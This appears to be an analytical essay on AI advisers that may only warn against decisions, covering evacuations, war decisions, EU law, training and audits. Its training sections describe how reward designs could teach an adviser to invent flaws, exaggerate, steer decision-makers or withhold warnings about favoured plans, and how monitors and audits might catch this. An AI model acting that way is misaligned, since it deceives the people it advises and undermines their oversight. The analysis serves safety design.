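Suppose a chief executive is about to sign a contract to buy a competitor. A good deal would gain her company $300 million, and a bad one would cost it $500 million. The adviser warns that the valuation includes a customer who has since left. Checking this would take a week, with a 2% chance that another buyer would step in meanwhile. In the threshold formula, C is 2% of $300 million, or $6 million, and L is $500 million. The check is worthwhile if the chance that the deal is bad exceeds about 1.2%.

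If the seller's offer expires tonight, stopping to check means losing the deal, so C rises to $300 million and the threshold to 37.5%. The adviser therefore needs to know the deadline and whether it is real, since a seller may set a short one to keep the buyer from checking.

Until the chief executive signs the contract, the companies stay separate by default. Afterwards, the purchase goes ahead unless she withdraws, which may incur a large penalty. If bad news then arrives, a warn-only adviser could object to a proposal to withdraw but could not suggest withdrawing. Her board could reduce this problem by requiring her to approve the purchase again just before completion, because the adviser could object to that approval.

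Forethought's note on how AI should advise people describes a case where carrying on is the default from the start. The chief executive of a leading AI company asks for help after its safety team finds worrying behaviour in a new model. The team can neither prove nor rule out that the model is systematically deceptive. It recommends that the company stop developing more capable models until it has better tools for understanding them. Two competitors are reportedly close behind and do not plan to pause.

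A warn-only adviser can object to pausing if the chief executive presents this as a decision to pause, or to continuing if she presents it as a decision to continue. Her wording therefore determines which mistake the adviser can prevent, even though the facts are the same.

Forethought's approach is the main stated alternative to a warn-only rule, and it lets the adviser question how the chief executive has framed her choice. In the note's model answer, the AI admits it does not know the right decision. It suggests publishing the findings, talking to the other chief executives, going to the government, or pausing for 90 days with clear criteria for resuming. It also points out that her faith in her company's safety culture is self-serving and hard to verify, asks what would make her pause, and suggests involving the board and outside auditors. A warn-only adviser could criticise her reasoning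 but could not suggest any of the four options.

The note compares model answers its author wrote for four scenarios with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It calls the chatbots' answers to the chief executive "fairly bad" because they mostly analysed the competition in detail and rarely questioned how she was making the decision. The evidence is thin, because the author spent a couple of days on the work and judged the chatbots against answers the author had written. The author describes the conclusions as very tentative. Nobody tested whether people who received the model answers would make better decisions.

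Another scenario shows how this kind of adviser would handle disagreement. An OpenAI executive is about to meet the leaders of four teams to divide computing power among them. The AI first asks whether a meeting full of lobbying is a good way to make such an important decision. When the executive replies that there is no time for a longer process, it recommends a meaningful increase for the team that works on AI alignment. It adds that this advice rests partly on the benefits to society, not only on the company's near-term priorities. When the executive dismisses the team's worries as science fiction and asks for help justifying a minimal allocation, the AI explains where it disagrees and then helps.

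A warn-only adviser could have objected to the minimal allocation but could not have suggested a larger one. Forethought's rules give less protection against an adviser with its own agenda, because a dishonest adviser could make the same recommendation and hide its reason. But they let an adviser raise the danger of carrying on when nobody has proposed anything. For an executive whose company is already heading towards a disaster, this may matter more than protection from outlandish suggestions.

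An adviser that keeps questioning its users' decisions would soon annoy them. Forethought therefore wants it to challenge them mainly when the stakes are high, and suggests asking whether the user would be grateful for the challenge, at least in hindsight. This standard is vaguer than a ban on recommendations, so it would be harder to tell whether an adviser was following it.

### Evacuations and official decisions

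Suppose there is a 10% chance that a river will flood a town of 10,000 people. If it floods while everyone is at home, 50 people will die. An evacuation would prevent these deaths, but the hospital's patients would have to leave first, and moving them would kill one. The mayor should order the evacuation, since it would prevent five deaths on average and cause one.

Yet the order has a 90% chance of turning out to be unnecessary. An adviser trained to object to orders that people later regret might object to this one. To avoid that, it would need to judge whether the order makes sense given what the mayor knows now, which is harder to check afterwards than whether the town flooded.

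The harm from a delay also depends on how much time the mayor has. If the roads will close in 12 hours and the evacuation takes ten, a two-hour check would cause no deaths. A four-hour check would leave a fifth of the residents unable to get out and cause one death on average, as many as the evacuation itself. A hard stop would therefore have to lapse after two hours, much as the Shanghai hospital's system lets a prescription through if the pharmacist does not reply in time. Without a time limit, it could cause dangerous delays like those in the warfarin trial.

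The mayor has personal reasons to follow a mistaken warning against evacuating. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. If she cancels the evacuation after a warning and the town floods, the residents suffer most of the harm, and she can say that she followed the system's advice. If she overrides the warning and the river stays within its banks, she takes most of the blame for emptying the town needlessly against that advice.

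One remedy is to make the mayor sign a decision every few hours if she chooses not to evacuate while the river is high, so that the adviser could object to waiting. But if the only options are to wait or evacuate, objecting to waiting amounts to recommending an evacuation. Supporters of a warn-only rule would have to either accept such disguised recommendations or leave the adviser unable to help a mayor who does nothing.

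Everyday policy work raises the same problem. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a senator's aide has to recommend two or three of about a dozen health bills. The senator wants bills that can pass and will be popular in her state. Forethought wants the AI to recommend bills that meet those criteria, then add separately that a bill on pandemic preparedness could matter enormously even though it is not a political winner. A couple of the chatbots mentioned this, but only in passing. A warn-only adviser would have nothing to object to until the aide drafted her memo, and even then it is unclear whether leaving out a bill counts as an action.

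Officials may also follow warnings that fit what they already believe and discount the others, which is called selective adherence. Suppose software in a benefits office warns against 10% of the claims that staff are about to approve, at the same rate for locals and immigrants. If staff expect immigrants to cheat, they might act on 60% of the warnings about immigrants and 30% of those about locals. They would then turn down 6% of the immigrants' claims they had been about to approve, but only 3% of the locals'. Limiting the software to warnings would not prevent this, because the unfairness comes from how staff respond to them.

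A minister could use her adviser in the same way. She could cite its warning as a respectable reason to drop a plan she never liked, yet override a warning about her favourite project and say that the final decision is hers.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act tries to ensure that people can oversee AI systems that give recommendations, rather than banning the recommendations. Its rule on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14* (2026), covers "high-risk" systems, including some used to decide who receives public benefits. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the systems give information or recommendations to human decision-makers. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output.

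Teaching officials about automation bias may not be enough. In Skitka's study, teaching students about it reduced only their commission errors, in which they followed wrong automated advice. Similar training might help officials resist a bad recommendation or a false alarm, but do little for those who assume an action is safe because a warn-only adviser hasn't warned against it.

Article 14 also requires a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". For a machine that acts by itself, this may mean standing still. But when officials switch off a warn-only adviser, their decisions go ahead without its warnings. A safe state would at least require telling everyone who relies on the adviser that it is off.

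These requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July.

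Some warn-only advisers might be exempt from the requirements. *Chapter III*, a copy of part of the Act from the law firm Hannes Snellman, includes an exemption for certain systems that detect when a decision departs from earlier ones. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, or systems meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A tool that compares an official's decision with past cases and flags it for a colleague to review might qualify.

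A tool that warns against decisions without precedent would treat precedent as the standard for a good decision. This may work well for routine permits, where an unusual decision is often a mistake. In an emergency, the right decision may have no precedent, and the tool would object to it for that reason.

### Decisions to strike

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, and armed forces already use AI to propose action. The American Maven Smart System helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using it needed only 20 people to roughly match the performance of a targeting unit of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, US commanders reportedly received information in minutes that used to take hours or days. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* (2026) describes similar uses by Ukraine, which trains targeting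 models on battlefield data in its Delta command system, and by Israel, which has used systems called Gospel and Lavender in Gaza.

A warn-only adviser could check the targets that such systems propose. Pausing to check for civilians does little harm if the target is a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow, but if the target is a rocket launcher about to fire at a town, the delay could lead to deaths there. Neither the town's residents nor the people living near the launcher have any say in the decision. Because a strike cannot be undone, the case for pausing is strong whenever the strike can wait.

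Commanders can be wrong about whether they have time. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes believed they were under attack and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. They might well have also rejected a warning not to fire.

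Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone in the public group was 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a second opinion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether this opinion was right. Because there were only two possible answers, an opinion that contradicted the participant's worked much like a warning.

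In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, they estimated that cadets followed the advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how reliable the advice was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that the source had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. For the public, the figures were nearly equal (11.7% and 11.4%). An adviser that states its track record might therefore help trained officers more than other people.

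The study also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. These figures probably overstate people's reluctance to take advice. They come from 516 trials with cadets and 1,592 with the public, roughly the total number of easier rounds with any AI advice, so they seem to include trials in which people were right from the start, received the same answer from the AI and kept it.

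The experiment measured only commission errors. Participants who received no advice could not revise their answers, so the researchers could not test whether cadets become less careful when an AI raises no objection. That question would matter more for a warn-only adviser.

West Point's training may not explain the difference between the groups either. Cadets were better at the task before they received any advice, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public, although the researchers adjusted for this. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. A 12-minute exercise done for a little course credit is also weak evidence of how officers behave in combat.

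### Weapons that can only refuse

Some researchers want the weapon itself to be able to block an attack. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an "ethical governor" for autonomous drones. Before a drone fires, the governor checks the planned attack against the laws of war and the mission's rules. It blocks the attack if any rule forbids it or no rule requires it. In a simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the rules protected the cemetery as cultural property.

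The governor can refuse an attack, but it also helps decide how to carry out a permitted one, which a warn-only rule would forbid. It searches for the weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least damage to everything else. In another simulation, the drone found a convoy near a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The governor chose a release point that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

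In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) argues that the governor could not work as intended because it depends on other systems to identify combatants, and those systems did not exist. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but recognising a person is still easier than knowing whether that person is taking part in the fighting. Sharkey also worries that nobody would be clearly accountable when an autonomous weapon made a mistake.

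Another of Sharkey's objections would hold even if the technology improved. He distinguishes the "easy" problem of choosing a weapon that limits the damage from the "hard" problem of deciding whether to attack at all. If a target is near a school with 200 children, software might find a bomb that kills 50 instead of 200. Sharkey thinks an accountable commander must decide whether any military gain could justify those deaths.

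Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, avoid this problem by giving the software a much smaller role. In their proposal, minimally-just AI, a human chooses the target and orders the strike. The weapon can only abort, and only if it unexpectedly detects a protected symbol such as a red cross, a protected site, or people surrendering. For instance, a guided bomb might turn away from a railway bridge because a passenger train was approaching. If the planners already knew about a red cross at the target and had judged it to be fake, the weapon would go ahead. It would also keep a log for later review.

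The software does more than warn, since it can abort the strike without asking the commander. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, Owuamanam (2026) calls for a treaty banning weapons that select and attack people without meaningful human control. Software that only calls off strikes ordered by humans is very different, and such a ban could leave room for it. Galliott and Scholz fear that a broader ban on AI in weapons would rule it out.

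An obvious objection is that enemies could protect themselves by painting red crosses on their tanks. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is already illegal, and that armed forces could expose fakes by checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross. Someone could also alter a real red cross so that people recognise it but the software does not. In one experiment, researchers put marks on stop signs that made an image classifier label every one as a 45 mph speed-limit sign. Another team found that the altered signs did not fool software that first locates the sign in a scene, as a weapon would have to. Galliott and Scholz accept that this needs more research.

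Surrender is harder to recognise than a symbol because it depends on how people behave. The philosopher Robert Sparrow questions whether autonomous weapons could recognise it, and notes that the literature had hardly discussed this. If the software missed a surrender, the strike would go ahead as it would with an ordinary weapon, so the software might seem unable to make matters worse.

But it could make planners less careful. Suppose planners notice nine out of ten cases in which civilians are near a target, and the weapon detects the civilians in 80% of the cases the planners miss. The share of all cases with civilians nearby that end in a strike falls from 10% to 2%. If planners start to rely on the weapon and notice only half of the cases themselves, the share returns to 10%.

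Aborting must also be safe. A bomb that turns away from a bridge needs somewhere harmless to land, and the commander can usually order another strike later. The same software would be dangerous in a missile that defends a city, because aborting an interception lets the incoming missile through. Doing nothing can be the deadliest option there, as it can in aircraft collision avoidance.

### Attack alarms and decisions to go to war

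A warn-only adviser could not report incoming missiles, because that is a situation alert. Such an alarm prompts leaders to act, whereas the adviser can only object to the response they propose.

An adviser would often have good grounds to object. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in 100,000, and an alarm detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Only about 1% of alarms would be real, so the adviser should object to a counterattack that relies on the alarm alone.

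But if the attack is real, the country might lose its own missiles by waiting. Whether leaders can safely wait depends largely on what their predecessors built. If the country has submarines that would survive a first strike, leaders can wait to see whether any missiles land and still respond. If all its missiles are in known silos, they may feel they have to launch within minutes. A government that wants to benefit from an adviser's objections would therefore have to invest beforehand in making it safe to wait.

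Decisions to start a war usually allow more time, but an AI adviser would have little experience to draw on. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, point out that a war involves many decisions to use force but only one decision to start it. Each new war tends to involve a different enemy, so past cases may be a poor guide. Developers also cannot easily compare versions of a system, because only a handful of leaders would ever use it.

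There is also no way to find out what would have happened if leaders had decided differently. Suppose an adviser objects to a pre-emptive strike because the enemy's troop movements look like an exercise. If the government holds back and no attack follows, the adviser may have prevented a needless war, or the enemy may have changed its mind. If an attack does follow, the warning will look like a disastrous mistake, even if it was reasonable at the time. A government cannot learn from such cases how readily its adviser should object, so it would have to decide this largely by judgement.

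## Training a model to warn and not recommend

The developer of a warn-only adviser has to turn judgements like these into a rule a model can learn. Telling an existing model to "object to bad plans and never suggest better ones" would leave most of the hard cases undecided.

### Writing the rule

The rule should define warnings narrowly enough for people to check each warning. For instance, it could let the adviser object only when it can name a specific error in the plan and the harm that could result. The adviser could then say "The order relies on case counts from six days ago, so the drug may go to the wrong city," but not "This order seems unwise," which the minister's staff could not check.

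Comparisons between plans are harder to classify. Suppose an order would work, but a different split of the drug would save twice as many people. If the adviser may object that a better plan exists, the minister can find that plan by trial and error, as she could with a comparative critic. But an adviser forbidden to make that objection has to let a wasteful order pass. A developer whose main worry is steering should probably forbid it anyway, since a biased adviser could raise the same objection to almost any order.

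The developer also has to decide what happens when the minister asks, "Then what should I do?"

| Possible reply | Does it follow the rule? |
|---|---|
| "I can't suggest a plan. My objection is that the case counts are six days old." | Yes |
| "An order based on today's counts would not have this flaw." | Arguably, because the remedy follows from the objection |
| "Have you thought about starting with the northern port?" | No, because it is a recommendation phrased as a question |
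| No reply | Yes, but she may think the adviser has broken down |

The first reply is the safest because it is open about the restriction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes a similar case. A developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for a distance in miles. The model should mention that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres.

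General-purpose assistants otherwise follow a very different rule. OpenAI wants its models to point out briefly when a request may conflict with the user's long-term goals, and then respect the user's decision. In one example, a user saving for a home asks for a resignation letter. The model warns that quitting without another source of income could delay the purchase, and then lists other paths to consider, which a warn-only adviser could not do.

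OpenAI also forbids its models to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users, which includes selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts. It considers it a form of lying to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, though a developer can override this default with explicit instructions. OpenAI last revised the document in August 2026, and the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* does not mention these points.

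Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) similarly states that Claude should share relevant information unless other considerations outweigh this, and should not create false impressions through selective framing, even if every statement is true. Anthropic adds that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the document. A warn-only adviser might be such a model.

An adviser that objected to plans A, B and C while hiding an equally serious flaw in plan D would violate both sets of standards. But even an honest warn-only adviser withholds any better plan it has found. The developer should therefore tell the minister explicitly about the restriction, so that she doesn't assume there is no better plan.

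### Choosing the plans

Once the rule exists, a developer can have a model write training examples and rank possible replies by how well they follow the rule. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses its constitution for both purposes. The examples should include users who plead for a recommendation, because real users will do the same.

Real decisions are valuable examples because their flaws are realistic, but the model's training data probably includes the outcomes of famous ones. The model could then object to the plan for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba because the invasion failed, without identifying what was wrong with the plan. To avoid this, the developer could change the names and details, or use decisions made after the training data ends.

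Invented plans avoid this problem, and the developer knows where the flaws are. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI used planted flaws to train a model that criticises computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code, then described them as if they had found them while reviewing someone else's work. However, planted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones, so a model could do well in training and still miss the mistakes that officials make.

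Each flawed plan should come with a corrected version that is otherwise identical, so the model can't succeed by learning that long plans, or plans about epidemics, tend to be bad. Security researchers already test models this way. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, used 916 functions with security flaws from real programs, each paired with the same function after programmers had fixed it.

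The training data also need to include plans that are unusual but sound. If every flawed plan in the data is unusual and every sound one is familiar, the model will learn to warn against unusual plans.

| | Familiar plan | Unusual plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Divide the drug by the usual formula, using today's case counts | Send it by fishing boat because the coast road has flooded |
| Flawed | Divide it by the usual formula, using counts from six days ago | Send it by fishing boat, although it must stay cold and the boats have no refrigeration |

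### Rewards that teach the wrong lesson

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. The obvious rewards for a warn-only adviser all fail in different ways.

Suppose the minister rates the adviser after every order. She gives silence four points out of five, a warning that turns out to be right five, and a false alarm one. Warning earns more than silence only when

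5p + 1 × (1 − p) > 4

which means that p, the chance that the order is flawed, must be above 75%. If a second look is cheap, the adviser should warn at 1%. It would instead learn to stay silent about an order that is as likely as not to be a serious mistake. If she also resents correct warnings about plans she likes and gives them three points, it would learn never to object to those plans at all.

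Rewarding the adviser for each warning she heeds encourages it to object too often and to exaggerate. If 20 of her 1,000 orders are flawed, an adviser that objects only to those can get at most 20 points. One that objects to every order gets 200 if she heeds one warning in five, and more if it makes every problem sound catastrophic. Deducting a point for each warning she ignores would not fix this, because the adviser would then do best by objecting to plans she already doubts.

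If the developer instead rewarded good final outcomes, training could teach the adviser to lie in order to steer the minister towards a better plan. Suppose plan A is sound and would save 60 lives, while plan D, the next on her list, would save 100. If the adviser stays silent about A, it scores 60 points. If it invents a flaw in A and she heeds nine such warnings in ten, it averages 96.

The adviser would learn to steer decisions towards better scores on whatever the developer measures, which may not save more lives. If the measure is deaths within a month, the adviser will favour plans whose harms appear later. If it is the share of orders that go wrong, the adviser can get a perfect score by objecting until the decision-maker signs no orders.

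### Scoring what could be known at the time

A better approach is to score each objection against the information available when the adviser made it. A panel of experts would see the minister's order and the data the adviser could consult, but not the outcome. The panel would then decide whether the order had a serious flaw and whether the adviser had described it accurately.

Suppose the minister signs an order with a 3% chance of failure that nobody could have reduced, and it fails. The adviser is not penalised for staying silent. If it had objected with an invented reason, it would get no credit despite the failure. The panel also scores each objection separately, so the adviser gains nothing from the plan the minister chooses next. This removes the reward for steering her, as long as the experts can recognise an exaggerated objection.

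Experts also have to score the cases where the adviser gave no warning, or an adviser that never objected would never lose points. This takes a lot of work when flaws are rare. In the earlier example, only four of the 935 orders that passed without a warning were flawed, so reviewing 100 of them at random would find about 0.4 missed flaws on average. Planting flaws reduces the work because nobody has to search for them.

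Replacing the experts with a language model would also be cheaper, but the model might reward good writing even when the advice is poor. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, Atkinson (2026) compared several AI systems that advise universities on which students need help. A language model acting as judge preferred one system over another, even though the first agreed with the study's standard for correct decisions 56% of the time and the second 65%. Atkinson argues that such judges reward fluent advice whether or not it is warranted.

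### Separating the estimate from the decision

So far the adviser has both estimated the risk and decided whether to warn. A developer can separate these steps by training a model only to estimate the probability that an order is seriously flawed. Ordinary software then compares the estimate with a fixed, published threshold and sends a warning if the estimate is higher. The government can set the threshold with the formula given earlier, and can change the threshold without retraining the model.

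Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a similar design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own. It would develop theories to explain data and use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. It could also guard against dangerous AI agents by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high. A minister's adviser would apply the same idea to people's proposed actions, usually warning instead of blocking.

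To train the estimator, a developer can use a scoring rule that makes accurate probabilities pay. The Brier score, a common choice, gives a penalty of

(p − y)²

where p is the estimate and y is 1 if the panel finds a serious flaw and 0 if it doesn't. For orders that have a 20% chance of a flaw, an estimate of 20% leads to an average penalty of 0.16. An estimate of 0% leads to 0.20 and one of 50% to 0.25. The estimator thus has no reason to exaggerate a danger or play it down.

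Rare flaws weaken this incentive. If 2% of orders are flawed, an estimator that answers "2%" every time has an average penalty of only 0.02, so it has little left to gain by learning to tell orders apart. Developers would therefore train it on many more flawed plans than officials actually propose, and correct the estimates afterwards. If half of the training plans were flawed, the correction is

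real odds = estimated odds × 0.02 / 0.98

An estimate of 50% then becomes 2%, and one of 90% becomes about 16%. If a developer forgot this step and set the threshold at 2%, the adviser would object to orders with only a 0.04% chance of being flawed.

The developer must also have the estimator compare the order with doing nothing, which requires it to predict what would happen in both cases. In the flood example, moving the hospital's patients would kill one person on average, so an estimator asked only whether the evacuation would cause harm would give a high probability. A fixed threshold would then produce a warning against an order that saves five people for each one it kills.

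General-purpose models may need explicit instructions to give these numbers. By default, OpenAI wants its models to express uncertainty in everyday language and avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them.

Even with a published threshold, a biased estimator can selectively withhold warnings by skewing its estimates. But every order still has a recorded estimate, including those that draw no warning, so auditors can later compare the estimates with the flaws that people find.

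### Do current models object too much or too little?

Models have been able to write useful criticism for several years. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., OpenAI, 2022) reports that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they read criticism from models trained to write it. A model trained by McAleese and colleagues (2024) caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Code is a favourable case for model criticism because people can often settle a dispute about a bug by running the program.

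How often newer models object depends heavily on what the user asks for. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on six scenarios about how organisations use AI. In each, two things were correlated, but the data could not show that one caused the other. When the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, the models pointed this out in 92% to 100% of their responses. When it asked for practical advice, they did so in only 7% to 18%. Only one of the 200 responses to prompts that requested a recommendation, or a rationale for a recommendation, included the caution.

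The models had the knowledge to object, because they expressed the caution in 71% to 100% of cases after a single follow-up prompt to reconsider the judgement "from the perspective of causal relationships". Okumura suggests having one AI propose plans and another check them. This supports giving an adviser the role of critic, but not banning recommendations, because an organisation could use both AIs.

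Okumura's study also cannot show whether the models objected too much when asked to be critical. The evidence was too weak in every scenario, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. In a small preliminary test, Liu and Gao found that asking a model to think again can produce false alarms. They had the model revisit its verdicts on 30 pairs of functions in light of possible concerns. It changed seven verdicts, five of them because it wrongly decided that a corrected function was flawed.

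Atkinson's study of student advice suggests that GPT-4o is biased towards recommending action. It used records of 800 students at the Open University in Britain. For each student, GPT-4o could recommend a call from a tutor, extra material, a reminder, a lighter workload or no action. Eight weeks into the course, 30% of students needed help by the study's rule for correct decisions, but GPT-4o recommended action for 73%. At a university with 10,000 students, that would mean over 4,000 unnecessary contacts.

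A warn-only adviser similarly chooses between warning and staying silent, but nobody has tested whether it would show the same bias. The study is also weak evidence of a general bias. The rule relied mainly on marks, lateness and use of the course website, so a student with good marks and punctual work usually counted as needing no help, even if that student later failed. Some of GPT-4o's extra recommendations may therefore have been sensible. The main results table gives 90% agreement between this version of GPT-4o and the rule, which is impossible if GPT-4o recommended action for 43 percentage points more students than the rule did. Another passage gives 52%, which is possible. GPT-4o is also an old model, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT in February 2026.

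Atkinson also tried to correct the bias with instructions. A version of GPT-4o that looked up relevant records had recommended action for too many students, by 28 percentage points. Atkinson then told it that most students need no help, gave it criteria for each action, added examples and made its output less random. After these changes, it recommended action for too few students, by about 6 points. Atkinson concludes that prompts cannot reliably set how often a model intervenes, and contrasts this with small models trained on labelled cases, which had almost no bias. But the instructions helped a great deal, raising agreement with the rule from 67% to 88%. The trained models did well partly because they learned from labels produced by that same rule. A warn-only adviser trained in this way would copy any mistakes in its panel's judgements.

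Models can also object too little, especially when someone assures them that a plan is safe. Liu and Gao asked models to look for security flaws using notes from a program that analyses code. Some notes were false assurances that the code included a safety check, and others were false alarms that a check was missing. The study covered 11 model configurations and 16,572 reviews.

False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and often improved it, because the model searched for the check and found it. An assurance gives a model less reason to search, much as the silence of Skitka's cockpit aid gave students no reason to look at the gauges.

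This matters for a ministry because the documents that accompany an order contain many assurances. If someone writes in a cover note that the statisticians have confirmed the case counts, the adviser may accept this without comparing the dates. An official who wants an order to pass could add such a note deliberately.

Telling models to be suspicious did not reliably help. The best instruction in the study, which presented assurances as claims to verify, improved accuracy by 18 points at first but failed when Liu and Gao repeated the test on new code. Checking each note against the code in a separate request, and then showing the model which notes were wrong, worked better. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes were false and did not lower it when they were true. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant. An adviser could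 likewise check each factual claim in an order against the ministry's data before it estimates the risk.

Limiting the adviser to a fixed list of objections may also cause it to miss problems. In the preliminary test, a model that reviewed code without help judged 10 of the 30 pairs correctly. With a checklist of requirements, it got five or six right, because it called more functions safe after finishing the list. The test is too small to be conclusive, but a developer who limits the reasons an adviser can give, in order to prevent steering, should check whether it still looks for other problems.

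Models may do even worse when experts have to rely on judgement. In the code reviews, programmers had already found and fixed each flaw, so the researchers could check a model's verdict against a known answer. There is rarely a known answer for a minister's epidemic strategy, which makes it harder to train an adviser and to tell whether the training worked. Developers may therefore be able to train an adviser to notice old case counts or missing lorries well before they can train one to tell a bad strategy from a good one.

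## Auditing warnings and silences

Once a ministry starts using a warn-only adviser, it needs to find out whether the training worked. Its ordinary records include the adviser's warnings, which someone can check later, but not the cases where the adviser stayed silent, unless the ministry arranges to record them. Even a warning is hard to judge if the minister heeds it, because she drops her order and nobody sees what the order would have done.

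| What happened | What the ministry learns without an audit |
|---|---|
| The adviser warned, and the minister signed anyway | Whether the order went wrong |
| The adviser warned, and the minister dropped the order | Very little, because the order never took effect |
| The adviser was silent, and the minister signed | Whether the order went wrong, if anyone traces the failure back to it |

The warnings the minister overrides are the easiest to follow up, but they are not a fair sample. Of the adviser's 65 warnings about 1,000 orders, 16 were correct. If the minister acts on 90% of the correct warnings and 20% of the false alarms, she overrides about 41 warnings, of which only one or two are correct. An auditor who looked only at overrides would conclude that about 4% of the adviser's warnings are correct, when the true figure is about 25%.

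### Logs and running signals

The ministry should record every review, including those that produce no warning. Each entry should include the text of the order, the time, the data the adviser used and how old they were, the model's version and instructions, any risk estimate, the output, and what the minister then did. *Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice* describes hospital software that recorded every alert and the doctor's response. Such a record is enough to study overrides, but it cannot show whether the software checked the prescriptions it did not flag.

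If an order fails, investigators with a full log can rerun the same model on the same information. They can see whether it lacked the latest case counts or had them and raised no objection, but they cannot tell from a log whether a silence was justified. The log also lets them catch an official who narrows the adviser's instructions to legal errors the day before plan D arrives. By comparing the log with the register of signed orders, auditors can find orders the adviser never reviewed. They can also spot staff who submit one variant after another until the objections stop.

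Staff also need to know at once if the adviser stops working. At Wimbledon, three points were played before anyone noticed that Hawk-Eye was off. Each order could carry a line showing that the adviser is running, such as "Review finished at 9:40, using this morning's case counts. No objection." The line should not say "approved" or include anything that looks like approval. At Penda's clinics, a third of the treatments with a green tick contained an error.

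Some failures would leave the signal on. For example, the adviser might finish every review but no longer compare orders with the data. To catch this, the ministry could submit an obviously flawed test order every morning and switch the signal off if the adviser does not object. It could also track the number of warnings. An adviser that normally objects to 6.5% of orders has only about a 0.1% chance of staying silent on 100 in a row, so such a run would justify an investigation. These checks would not catch an adviser that works normally except when plan D comes up.

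### Reviewing silent cases

To find out how often silence is wrong, experts have to examine orders that drew no warning. The auditor should pick these at random, mix them with orders that did draw warnings, and hide the adviser's output from the experts. Experts who knew an order had drawn no warning might examine it less carefully.

Suppose they review n silent orders and find no flaws. If a share q of all silent orders were flawed, the chance of such a clean sample would be

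(1 − q)ⁿ

which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is therefore about 3/n. *Missing data as data* calls this the rule of three and credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug-safety staff use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, because the absence of cases does not prove that the drug is free of the risk.

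If an auditor checks 300 silent orders and finds no flaws, the auditor can conclude only that fewer than 1% of silent orders are flawed. The adviser in the example is silent about 935 of every 1,000 orders. If 1% of those were flawed, it would miss about nine flaws for every 16 it caught, so its sensitivity would be 63% instead of 80%. Even at the actual rate of four flawed orders in 935, a random sample of 300 silent orders would contain no flawed ones 21% of the time.

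The rule also assumes that the experts find every flaw in the orders they read. If they find only half, the limit doubles to 2%. They may also reject sound orders. If they reject 2% of them, a sample of 300 would produce about six false misses and only one real miss, so a second panel should confirm each finding.

Auditors can find more misses by concentrating on silent orders with a recorded risk just below the warning threshold. Suppose three of the four missed flaws are among the 100 silent orders with the highest risk estimates. Reviewing those 100 would find three flaws, compared with an average of 0.4 in a random 100. However, an adviser biased towards plan D would probably give it a low risk estimate, so auditors should still choose part of the sample at random.

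### Seeded errors in airports

Auditors can plant flaws instead of searching for rare ones. Airports do this on a large scale with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The security screener presses a button to report a suspected threat and learns immediately whether it was projected. The projected images appear on 1% to 4% of bags. Airports use them to measure each screener's performance and to give screeners practice, since people are worse at finding things that rarely occur.

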